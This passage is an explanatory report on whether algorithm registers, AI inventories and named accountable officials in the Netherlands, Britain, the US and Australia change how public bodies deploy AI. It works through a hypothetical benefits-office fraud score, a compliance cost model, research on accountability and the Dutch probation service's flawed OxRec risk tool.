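# Do mandatory registers and named accountable officials change how organisations deploy AI?

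## What do these rules require, and what would count as a change?

Governments use software to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which travellers to search at customs and who gets a medical appointment first. Since about 2022, several have responded to worries about such systems with two kinds of rule. One requires an organisation to list the AI systems it uses or publish a statement about them. The other requires it to name a senior person who is accountable for them.

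An organisation could obey all of these rules and still run the same AI systems it would have run without them, so compliance alone doesn't show that the rules affect deployment. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, and includes decisions to launch, modify, restrict or withdraw it.

### The instruments

An algorithm register is a public list of algorithms or AI systems in use, with a description of each. The Dutch government runs a national one, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, mainly those with a large impact on people. An AI inventory is a list of AI uses that an organisation compiles for itself or for a central authority, whether or not the list is published. Some lists fit both definitions. US federal agencies, for example, compile an "inventory" but must also post a version of it online.

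A transparency statement is a published summary of how an organisation uses and governs AI. It does not have to list individual systems. An accountable official is a named senior person who must answer for the organisation's compliance with AI rules. A use case owner answers for only one use, such as a chatbot.

*Het Algoritmeregister voor Publieke Organisaties*, a Utrecht University poster by van Vliet and Nieuwenhuizen, gives a working definition in which a register tells society about an organisation's algorithms and about "the entity who is responsible for them". The Dutch register only weakly identifies who is responsible. Its entry form, which the interior ministry sets out in Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), has fields for the organisation and a contact address but none for a responsible person. The ministry suggests that organisations will probably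 want to record that in their internal registers.

### A benefits office and its fraud score

Suppose a national benefits office receives 50,000 claims a year. It buys a machine-learning model that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for likelihood of fraud, and it sends the 1,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators, who can withhold payment while they look into them. The rules the office must follow for the model depend a good deal on which government it belongs to.

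In Britain the office would have to publish a record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers any central government tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. Scoring and triage count as influence even if a person takes the final decision, and one of the policy's examples is a score that helps a department judge eligibility for benefits. The office would fill in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*, which has one tier for general readers and one for specialists. The duty applies from the pilot stage, but the policy doesn't require the office to publish before it starts using the model. Organisations may be less specific about details that would help people game a tool. The office could therefore describe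 the fraud model's data only in broad terms, though a wrongly flagged claimant would probably want to know about the data most.

A Dutch office would face a softer demand. The interior ministry noted in its 2024 standard that no legal duty to register existed yet, and two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, complain in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, their bill on risk-profiling algorithms, that there is still none. Ministries have instead made promises to parliament. The register concentrates on high-risk AI systems, as EU law defines them, and on "impactful" algorithms, which in *IAMA* (2026), the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms, include those with direct legal consequences for people. Fraud scores fall well within the register's intended scope. The body that pays Dutch state pensions and child benefit had already listed two algorithms that select cases by risk,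 according to a letter from the social affairs minister to parliament (Ministerie van SZW, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2025).

An office that fills in the whole Dutch form has to describe the algorithm's purpose, the arguments for and against using it, the alternatives considered, the human checks, the risks and the data. But only six of the publicly visible fields are mandatory: name, short description, organisation, status, contact details and category. An office could therefore publish an entry whose fields for risks and human checks show only a notice that the organisation left them empty.

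The American rules go furthest. They come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and specifically from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to all agencies. Each agency must update its inventory at least once a year and appoint a chief AI officer, who maintains it. OMB also presumes that certain uses are "high-impact", and the detection of fraud in government services is on that list. For such a use the agency must do the following before launch:

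- test the model under conditions that reflect real use;
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who had no part in developing the model then reviews;
- get a signature from the individual who accepts the risk.

These rules set launch conditions, so a system may not go into use until somebody has registered or assessed it. OMB added a stop-use rule for systems already in use. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document the required practices for their high-impact systems, and had to discontinue any that fell short.

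The benefits office would have ways around this. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. The presumption applies only if the score is a "principal basis" for a decision, so an official could argue in writing that the investigators decide and the score only points them to a file. Someone other than the chief AI officer can sign for the risk, since OMB wants officials to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level.

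Australia has all of the remaining instruments. Under the *Standard for AI transparency statements* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the central body for government technology, the office would publish a statement classifying its AI use by type and domain, describing its safeguards and briefly mentioning any use that may significantly affect the public. It would not have to list the fraud model as such. The model would instead appear in an internal register, because the scope criteria in the DTA's *Appendix A* cover AI that materially influences administrative decisions. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* sets the register's contents, which include the name and email address of the use case owner, a risk rating before and after safeguards, and the date of the last impact assessment. Agencies send this register to the DTA every six months. The public can see it only if the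 agency chooses to publish it.

If the office rated the model high-risk, its accountable official would have to notify the central agency by email. Under the standard, that notice "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". Agencies may split the accountable official's role among several executives or give it to the chair of a committee. Under the earlier version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, these officials were responsible for implementing the policy but not, by default, for the AI uses themselves. The December 2025 update to the agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) introduced use case owners.

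If the office instead scored claims with a points table written by its own staff, with ten points for a recent change of address and twenty for a missing payslip, the claimant's experience and the risk of a wrongly delayed payment would be the same. But the table would drop out of the American inventory, because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. EU law draws a similar line. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that just 13 of the 273 impactful algorithms that 14 Dutch ministries had identified count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, and they attribute this to the exclusion of human-written rules. The Dutch registers do cover such tools. Rotterdam's city register, for instance, lists Avola, a rule engine that helps caseworkers assess welfare eligibility. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on algorithm registers, uses Avola as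 its case study.

### Five steps from paperwork to people

A rule can "work" in very different senses, so the five-step scale below distinguishes them, using the invented office as an example.

| Step | What it would look like at the benefits office | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Something is filed | The office publishes an entry for the model, or sends the central agency the name of its accountable official | Anyone who can see the list |
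| 2. The filing is complete and informative | A claimant can find out which data feed the score, what a high score sets off and how to object | A reader who knows how the office really uses the model |
| 3. Internal checks change | The office starts testing whether the model wrongly flags some groups more often than others | An auditor with access to the files |
| 4. A deployment decision changes | The office delays the launch, removes postcode from the inputs, restricts the model to large claims or withdraws it | An auditor, or procurement records |
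| 5. People affected are better off | Fewer honest claimants wait for their money | Payment and appeal records, surveys of claimants |

Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement without altering the decisions it was meant to influence. On this scale, a rule that gets an organisation only to step 1 or 2 has produced box-ticking, even if the entry is complete and well written. Such an entry can be useful to a journalist or a lawyer, but unless somebody uses it, the benefits office goes on scoring claims as before.

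Others use "box-ticking" more loosely. *The map is not the territory* credits Esther Nieuwenhuizen's research with the idea that a register can be a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling it in pushes organisations to take stock of their algorithms and look for risks. This is a disciplining effect, a change an organisation makes because it must describe itself, whether or not outsiders read the description. If the effect leads to new checks, it belongs at step 3 and is not box-ticking in the sense used here.

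Step 3 is an awkward middle case because an organisation can change its internal checks without changing its deployment. Organisational sociologists use the term decoupling for formal policies that daily practice doesn't follow. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that there is a less familiar version, in which an organisation carries out its policy, even diligently, but the activity has little to do with the goal. An example would be a benefits office that completes a forty-page assessment of every model but has never altered a model as a result.

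The steps do not always happen in order. A manager who learns that the fraud model must go on a public list may cancel it to avoid embarrassment. Step 4 then happens without step 1, and the register will have no record of it. Step 4 doesn't guarantee step 5 either. If the office withdraws the model and investigators go back to picking claims on a hunch, honest claimants could be worse off than they were with the model.

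### Why a growing list proves little

The easiest figure for governments to report is the number of register entries. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), for example, shows the Dutch register growing from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. Some of this growth may be progress, but without the total number of algorithms in use, the count can't show what share is registered.

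Take invented numbers again. A country's register has 100 entries, and its public bodies run 400 systems that belong on it. Two years later the register has 150 entries, but the public bodies now run 1,000 such systems. Coverage is the share of systems that ought to be registered that actually are:

coverage = registered systems that belong on the list ÷ all systems that belong on the list

Suppose a government's register grows from 100 AI systems to 150 while the number in use grows from 400 to 1,000. The register has grown by half, but its coverage has fallen from 25% to 15%, and the number of unlisted systems has risen from 300 to 850. A minister could truthfully announce the growth even though the public would know about a smaller share of the government's AI systems. AI use is spreading so fast that I expect this pattern to be common, though actual coverage figures are scarce.

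 Whenever AI use spreads faster than officials write entries, this will happen.

The number of registered tools can also be misleading. According to the Dutch social affairs minister's letter, the ministry and the bodies under it had 34 algorithms on the register, but ten fell outside the high-risk and impactful categories that parliament had asked about. British departments mark a tool they have stopped using as "Retired" and leave the record up, so a simple count of records includes tools no longer in use. Counts can also fall for legitimate reasons. One Dutch agency expected to list fewer algorithms than the 25 it had announced a year earlier, partly because it had ended a service.

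The number of AI uses in an inventory depends on definitions and on what officials let organisations leave out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software without reporting each one, unless the use is high-impact. That seems a sensible way to save effort, but inventories from two different years can then differ in length because the instructions differed.

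### What a causal claim needs

If the benefits office registers its fraud model in March and withdraws it in September, the register may not have caused the withdrawal. The supplier might have raised its price, or a court might have ruled against a similar model elsewhere. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) that outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to a regulatory procedure, so isolating the procedure's effect takes careful research.

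Six Dijkstra and Kathmann trace the political pressure over risk profiling in the Netherlands to scandals such as the childcare benefits scandal, in which badly considered use of algorithms harmed families. In 2021 parliament asked the cabinet to clean up the government's risk models, and in October of that year it passed a motion calling for a mandatory algorithm register. A Dutch office that dropped a risk model in 2022 might therefore have been carrying out the clean-up rather than responding to the register motion.

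To show that a rule changed how organisations deploy AI, a study needs a baseline, a comparison group and outcome data that do not come from the organisations themselves.

The baseline should be measured before the rule could have had any influence, which often means before its announcement. The British government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for departments in February 2024 and published the detailed scope that December. A study that began counting in December would miss any office that had dropped a hard-to-justify model over the summer. It would also lack a baseline from before disclosure for departments that had been publishing records voluntarily since 2022.

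A comparison group helps estimate what would have happened without the rule. Suppose offices under a new register withdrew 5 of every 100 scoring models in the year before it and 15 of every 100 in the year after, while offices in a neighbouring country with no register went from 6 to 13, perhaps because the same bad press reached both. Withdrawals rose by 10 per 100 models in the first group and 7 in the second, so at most 3 per 100 can be attributed to the register. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance, and attributing it to the register assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

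Governments sometimes create a comparison group by accident when they introduce a rule in phases. The British rollout began with 17 bodies, nearly all of them large ministries, and left the rest for a second phase, so for a while the rule covered only some bodies. The comparison is weak because a small agency differs from the Home Office in many ways and the second-phase agencies knew the rule would reach them. It would still be better than looking only at the first 17.

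Official evidence fails the last requirement most often, because organisations write their own register entries and compliance reports. If the benefits office states that it now reviews its model every quarter, that shows only that it filed the statement. Even the "independent" reviewer in the American rules works for the agency whose model is under review. Better outcomes to measure would be when payments reached claimants, the share of fraud decisions that a tribunal overturned, or what an outside auditor found in the files.

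## How could a public list or a named person change a decision about AI?

A rule requiring a register entry or a named official can change how the benefits office uses its fraud model only if it leads somebody to act differently. That could be someone outside the office who reads the entry, the staff who write it, a colleague who won't approve a launch without it, or the senior official who answers for the model.

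### A reader outside the organisation

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who direct Harvard's Transparency Policy Project, call their account of how disclosure works the action cycle. People learn something new and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed the information notices and adjusts. At the benefits office it would run like this:

1. The office publishes an accurate entry for its fraud model.
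2. Someone outside finds the entry and understands it.
3. That person acts on it, perhaps by appealing against a payment freeze or writing a news story.
4. Managers notice, and realise that the model is the cause.
5. Managers decide that changing the model is less trouble than putting up with the pressure.

If each step has a 60% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Real cycles often stop early. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

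According to the Transparency Policy Project, organisations that disclose information respond to users to improve their competitive advantage. A government benefits office lacks that incentive because claimants can't go to a rival office, as diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad hygiene grade. Pressure on the office has to come through the courts, the press or parliament, usually from people with the time and skill to interpret a technical register entry.

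*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the psychology of disclosure rules, cites the law scholar Cynthia Estlund on the American standard for communicating chemical hazards at work. In her view, the standard seems to affect employers' decisions more than employees', and to have more impact where a union can interpret the information. A welfare-rights group could interpret an algorithm register in the same way. Where no such group exists, step 3 will probably be rare.

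### The staff who write the entry

If employers reacted more than their workers did, disclosure can affect an organisation even when readers do little in response. This is the disciplining effect, and it can happen in two ways.

A public list can change decisions by revealing AI systems that managers had overlooked. An official compiling the inventory might ask every department which AI systems it uses and learn that a scoring system built by a contractor six years ago still influences decisions about housing supplements. Nobody has tested it since, and no manager ever decided to keep it. Now somebody has to explain it in writing, and switching it off may be easier.

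The other is the fear of being seen. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They suspect that disclosers overestimate how closely the public is looking. Most studies of calorie labels, for example, found little or no effect on what customers ordered. But Namba and colleagues compared five fast-food chains that had outlets in places with labelling laws to four chains that did not, from 2005 to 2011, and found that restaurants under the laws had added healthier main dishes.

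Average calories in main dishes changed similarly in the two groups, apparently because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories. The chains had changed their menus, but it is doubtful that their customers ate any better. In the same way, a benefits office could add a carefully tested model to its register and keep using the dubious one.

Loewenstein and colleagues also ask whether the effect will last once sellers realise how few people pay attention. An office that fears a scandal when it posts its first register entry may worry less by its tenth if nobody responds. If so, a study of a register's first year would overstate its lasting effect.

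Disclosure can even make conduct worse. Advisers who have admitted a conflict of interest may feel free to pursue their own interests, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. A manager who has published the fraud model's weaknesses might similarly feel that claimants have had fair warning.

The most common failure may be that the person compiling the list has no power over what is on it. A coordinator can discover that a model is indefensible and have nobody to tell except the manager who bought it.

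### A gatekeeper who can refuse

In gatekeeping, someone withholds something the project needs, such as money, a contract signature or access to the claims database, until the register entry exists. If the procurement officer can't sign for the fraud model without a register number, the project waits. That delay is itself a change in deployment (step 4 on the five-step scale), so gatekeeping is the most direct of the routes. It doesn't depend on outsiders reading the register or managers being embarrassed. The American launch conditions are gates of this kind, but British departments face none.

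An approval check can only stop projects that are submitted to it. A supplier might add a scoring feature in a routine update to software the office already owns, so no new contract triggers the check. The project team might describe the model as a pilot or as ordinary statistics. Even when a project is submitted, the approver might feel pressure to pass it because they report to the director who has promised the minister savings by April.

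Even a strict gate may require only that a register entry exists. Staff then learn to write it in the week before launch, after they have made every design choice, and the same model goes live a week late. The gate can change the model only if the gatekeeper can refuse a launch because of what the entry reveals.

### An official with something to lose

Suppose the office names its deputy director as the accountable official. She expects that someone will question her about the fraud model, so she asks her staff for information they would not otherwise have produced, such as error rates by age group. If the answers worry her, she holds back the launch. Naming her won't have this effect if she can't stop the launch, if she shares the role with four colleagues who each assume another is checking, or if nobody ever questions her.

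Psychologists have studied what such pressure does to a person's thinking. The main review is by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, list the four things that, according to that review, make people feel accountable:

- someone else is watching;
- others can trace the action to them;
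- they expect to have to give reasons;
- they expect consequences that depend on how someone judges their performance.

A rule that merely makes an organisation name somebody provides traceability, and the other three depend on what happens afterwards.

Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, 2017). The kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", in which people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, but don't know what the listener wants to hear. They also need to respect the listener. Lerner and Tetlock add that the listener should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about how the person reached the decision.

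*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why these conditions matter. The researchers asked 325 people about four political controversies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers told some of this second group that their partner was liberal, some that their partner was conservative, and the rest nothing about their partner's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, and half afterwards. The researchers then scored how many sides of an issue each person had considered and how well he or she had connected them.

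The results supported three predictions:

- People who knew their partner's politics shifted their stated opinions towards them.
- People who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, thought in a more complex and self-critical way.
- People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it, which the researchers call defensive bolstering.

The timing of the official's appointment at the benefits office could therefore matter a lot. A deputy director who takes responsibility for the fraud model while it is still a proposal has reason to look for its faults, whereas one who launched it two years before taking responsibility has reason to look for arguments in its favour. If she knows that the minister is keen on the model, she may favour it without examining it closely.

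Rules that threaten officials' careers could make this worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Such rules might therefore keep some bad systems running, because withdrawing a system means admitting a mistake.

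Accountability may make people try harder, but Lerner and Tetlock conclude that it does not reduce errors caused by a lack of training. A lawyer who signs for the fraud model may read every page of the file and still not notice that the test data came from the wrong years.

Arguing with a stranger about the death penalty is very different from approving software, and Tetlock himself warned Beck about the gap between the laboratory and the real world. Researchers who have tried to bridge that gap report mixed results. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) reviews 266 experiments and finds many desirable effects of accountability on individuals, but cautions that the findings don't always apply to public administration.

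Researchers at Accountable Governance, a Utrecht University project, gave professional regulators conflicting and incomplete information to judge. Accountability appeared to improve how accurately the regulators recalled the information, and it kept them from giving too much weight to what they had read last. *Accountable for What?* (2021) tested whether civil servants decide differently when the rules they answer for are more precise. Its experiments gave only tentative evidence that vaguer standards led to more effort, and precise rules did not make decisions more impartial.

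*Do the Right Thing* reports a study in which employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate. An official who answers to a minister is in much the same position.

### The case for expecting only paperwork

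An older line of thought in sociology and law suggests that all four routes will usually fail. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and funding, whether or not they help with the work. Because following them strictly would often get in the way of that work, organisations keep them separate from daily practice and avoid close inspection. On this view, the benefits office appoints an accountable official to look like a proper organisation, and announcing the appointment is enough to achieve that.

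Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it, and organisations respond by producing evidence that auditors can examine. An inspector enforcing AI rules could easily confirm that the benefits office has a signed impact assessment but would struggle to tell whether the model treats claimants fairly, so the office will put its effort into the assessment.

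In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure mandates seldom work because lawmakers have to choose the right information, disclosers have to present it well, and readers have to notice, understand and use it. Lawmakers keep adding mandates anyway because each one seems inexpensive. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the pair give twelve pages of examples, including a California requirement to tell casket buyers that no evidence shows a sealed casket preserves the body.

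These objections apply to some routes more than others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's is mostly about readers, so it weakens the case for the action cycle but hardly affects gatekeeping, which doesn't need a public. Power's is more serious for gatekeeping, since a gate is a kind of audit. Meyer and Rowan's applies to every route, but it leaves open how long practice can stay separate from what is on paper. For example, an AI compliance officer hired purely for show may still take the job seriously.

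### When publishing pays

A simple model shows when an organisation that cares only about its own costs would comply. It publishes when

p × F + B > C + L

Here p is the chance that someone detects a missing entry and F is the penalty that follows, so p × F is the expected penalty that publishing avoids. B is any benefit from publishing, such as goodwill. C is the cost of complying, mostly staff time, and L is the legal or reputational loss from what the entry reveals.

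Suppose a full entry for the fraud model would cost the benefits office €20,000 in staff time (C). The entry would also reveal that the model uses postcodes, and the office expects this to cost €60,000 in lawsuits and bad press (L). Goodwill is worth €5,000 (B), the penalty for a missing entry is €500,000 (F), and the chance of detection is 5% (p). The expected benefit of publishing, B + pF, is €30,000 and the cost, C + L, is €80,000, so the office doesn't publish. It would publish only if the chance of detection rose above 15%. A free template that cut C to zero would lower that threshold only to 11%.

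The office's chatbot answers questions about opening hours. Its register entry costs €3,000 to write and, because it reveals almost nothing, causes, say, €1,000 worth of trouble. The entry earns the same €5,000 in goodwill, so the office publishes it even if nobody ever checks. With weak enforcement, a register therefore fills up with harmless systems and omits the ones people would most want to know about.

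Besides staying silent or publishing a full entry, the office could publish a vague entry that omits the postcodes, which would cost €3,000 to write and cause €5,000 of trouble. It could also spend €30,000 on testing the model and removing the postcodes, which would cut the expected loss from a full entry to €10,000. The table gives each option's net cost after subtracting the goodwill that any entry earns. Under weak checks, inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing a missing entry and never read the entries they receive. Under strong checks, they have a 20% chance of noticing a missing entry and a 20% chance of rejecting a vague one, with the same penalty for both.

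| What the office does | Net cost under weak checks | Net cost under strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | €25,000 | €100,000 |
| Publishes a vague entry | €3,000 | €103,000 |
| Publishes a full entry, model unchanged | €75,000 | €75,000 |
| Repairs the model, then publishes a full entry | €55,000 | €55,000 |

An office that wants to limit its burden will tick the box with a vague entry when checks are weak, since that is by far the least burdensome option, and repair the model when checks are strong. The potential loss L gives the office a reason to hide the model, but also a reason to fix it once hiding becomes burdensome.

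If a government protected offices from lawsuits and criticism over what they disclose, it could get a fuller register without any change to the model. With L at zero, a full entry for the unchanged model would cost a net €15,000, so under strong checks the office would publish it honestly and leave the postcodes in.

The model leaves out a lot. Managers act on their guesses about p and L, and the telltale heart effect suggests that they may guess too high at first. Nobody makes this calculation for a system that everyone has forgotten, so the organisation has to discover it first. In the model, the office is also a single decision maker with a single budget. In practice, a fine on a public body may only move money between government accounts, and the manager who chose the vague entry may lose nothing.

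Naming an accountable official can place the penalty on someone able to do something about the model. But that official may also have signed last year's vague register entry. Correcting it now would mean admitting a breach, so the official has more to lose from an accurate entry than at the start, and a heavier personal penalty increases that loss.

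## Have the Dutch and British algorithm registers changed what public bodies do?

The Netherlands and Britain both ask public bodies to describe their algorithms on a public website, but do little to those that don't. If real organisations make the same trade-offs as the hypothetical benefits office, both registers should contain mostly harmless systems and vague entries. The Dutch evidence roughly fits this, although the register now also lists some tools that affect people's liberty. There is much less evidence for Britain.

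### How much of the Dutch state is on the list

The Dutch register has grown quickly. Open State Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, counted 610 entries on 2 December 2024, 323 of them new that year (*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes*, 2024). By June 2026 the total was 1,450, according to the Algorithm Register's monthly figures.

The Dutch register gained 81 entries between the November and December 2025 counts, but only 20 between April and May 2026. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament that several ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Public bodies probably hurried to meet that deadline, though the monthly figures don't separate ministries from municipalities, which publish most of the entries.

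The number of algorithms a Dutch municipality registers does not consistently match its size. Amsterdam lists 69 and Utrecht 45, but Asten, which has fewer than 20,000 residents, lists 13, while Breda, roughly ten times its size, lists two. More than 100 of the 342 municipalities list none. Breda is unlikely to use fewer algorithms than Asten, so the figures mostly reflect how many algorithms each municipality has got round to registering.

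Open State compared the register's 610 entries with an estimate of how many there should be. The developers of the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms estimate that a public body has about ten impactful algorithms on average, which makes 16,000 across 1,600 public bodies. Only 286 of the entries were for impactful algorithms, so the register covered just under 2% of the estimated total.

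The total of 16,000 assumes an average of ten impactful algorithms at each of 1,600 bodies. The ten is a guess, so the total could be far off. If the share of impactful entries was the same in June 2026 as in late 2024, the register held about 680 of them in June 2026, or 4% of the total. Coverage would still be only about 14% if the true average were three per body.

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, counted 433 AI systems that central government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Of these, 120 were in regular use, and only 5% of the 433 were on the register. That percentage is not quite a measure of the register's coverage, because departments rated most of the systems as minimal risk and no ministry had promised to register those.

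The best figures for how many algorithms public bodies use come from bodies that have searched their own offices. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) told parliament that the agency that runs business subsidies and support had published four algorithms in recent years. A taskforce set up by the agency then identified 38. The agency published nine of those, and by its own count had 13 on the register. Some of the rest may not belong there, but the agency used many more algorithms than its public entries suggested.

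### A promise rather than a law

Dutch registration is still voluntary. In *Netherlands*, a survey of the country's rules on automated decisions, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) write that a legal duty to register will follow later, but the government seems in no hurry. In September 2025 the state secretary for the interior told parliament that a legal duty was not, or not yet, opportune.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior decided against a law requiring registration. In a two-page note, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), officials argued that a law would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. But according to the state secretary's letter, complete and accurate registration depends on solid supervision. The ministry therefore rejected a law partly because of the cost of something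 it considers essential.

It instead offers norms that independent IT auditors could one day use to check public bodies, and a request that the government's internal audit service test the quality and completeness of the register's entries. By April 2026 the audit service's task seemed more modest. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), an article on the government's own website, describes it as finding out how organisations experience publishing and how consistently they complete their entries. Checking consistency would not establish whether the entries are true.

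The same article gives a target of 1,600 published descriptions in 2026. Any organisation can help meet such a target by listing its chatbot. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, calls registration "just the starting point" and suggests that public bodies should ask whether to discontinue some applications. Discontinuing one would be a changed deployment decision, step 4 on the five-step scale, but she gives no example of this.

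### What the people involved report

The most direct evidence on the register's effects comes from interviews. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, spoke to 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that compile registers, and others for the oversight authorities and societal watchdogs that ought to be reading them.

She found that public bodies do disclose selectively, as critics had claimed, and that neither watchdogs nor overseers currently find the registers useful. These readers have the most time and skill, so ordinary claimants are unlikely to find the entries useful either. The Dutch register, as she studied it, therefore reaches step 1, where something is filed, but mostly falls short of step 2, where an outsider can learn something from it. This also means that the action cycle, in which readers respond and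 the organisation adjusts, has hardly begun.

She concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Her more hopeful finding is that they may have a disciplining effect on public organisations, for which she considers them a meaningful box-ticking exercise.

The researcher herself calls the disciplining effect "potential", and interviews are limited evidence for it. They can show that officials believe the work made them more careful, but officials who have spent a year filling in entries have some reason to think the time was well spent. Nor can interviews separate the register's effect from other influences. Dutch officials were also dealing with the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal, a new algorithm unit at the privacy regulator and the approach of the EU's AI Act, any of which could make a cautious manager ask for a second look at a model.

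Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms* (2026) gives the clearest inside account of the effect, from the Dutch consumer and competition authority, the ACM. Kari Spijker, the ACM's specialist in algorithm governance, says that registering forced staff to decide what counts as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand their internal list. The ACM has many directorates that each watch different markets, which would explain why nobody had a complete view of its algorithms.

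The numbers partly support her account. In August 2025 the Ministry of Economic Affairs reported that the ACM had about 50 algorithms and had published two of them. By February 2026 the ACM had published 15. It had put none of its algorithms in the high-risk or impactful categories, so it could have published none of them without breaking any promise.

But the ACM also describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms, because companies under investigation might exploit the details. Neither Spijker nor the board member interviewed with her names an algorithm that the ACM changed or dropped after finding it. Better internal checks (step 3) require taking stock first, and the ACM's new questions about whether its systems are up to standard may amount to such checks. But an interview on a government website that promotes the register isn't strong evidence that they do.

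Registers may also take staff time away from repairing the algorithms they describe. The Ministry of Economic Affairs notes that IT staff are scarce in many agencies, and that the same people have to modernise old systems.

### Eight entries in two cities

Some critics expected little from registers from the start. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them for helping to make AI look like an ordinary public utility. Cath and Jansen (2021) criticised them for the same reason in *Dutch Comfort*. Helsinki's register had five entries, mainly chatbots, and Amsterdam's had three, covering parking control, the sorting of complaints about public spaces and the detection of illegal holiday lets.

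Listing was voluntary, and neither city had listed any systems from welfare or law enforcement, the areas where algorithms had done the most damage. Amsterdam's register covered only the city's own systems, so a resident could read about its crowd-monitoring experiment but not about the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive uses would probably never appear.

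Between January and August 2021, Amsterdam took two entries off its register's homepage, including one for software that recognised how people walk, which the city had used to enforce social distancing during the pandemic. Researchers writing about the register at the time could not find out why. The city may have stopped using the software, which would be a change in deployment, or it may only have stopped listing it, which would make the register less complete. Readers of the site could not tell which had happened.

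*Dutch Comfort* is a commentary on two registers that were then very new. One of its predictions has partly failed, since Dutch public bodies have now listed welfare tools, fraud-risk selections and the probation service's risk scores. Amsterdam, whose register merged into the national one in January 2025, has gone from three entries to 69. The city also created a separate framework in 2020 for checking algorithms for privacy, bias and legality, so if it now rejects more bad ideas, the register may have contributed little.

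Cath and Jansen also worried that a register makes contested technology look routine by highlighting its harmless uses. This concern has held up better than their other one, as the probation service's entry shows.

### The probation service's risk score

Three Dutch organisations provide probation services, which include advising prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicts. Since 2018 their staff have used OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that turns the answers to 13 multiple-choice questions into a percentage chance of reoffending and a label of low, medium or high risk. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

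In February 2026 the Dutch government published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the first investigation of algorithms by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). Inspectors read the software's code and version history and found that it had never worked as intended. It swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. Staff also had no way to record a severe mental illness, so the tool scored everyone as if they had none.

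The inspectors simulated the effect across the possible combinations of answers and did not recount real files. For general reoffending, the tool would have chosen a different risk category in about 21% of cases if the service had applied it properly. The category was too low in 14% of cases and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6% of cases. The inspectors did not examine whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, and the government has since told parliament that nobody can now reconstruct that.

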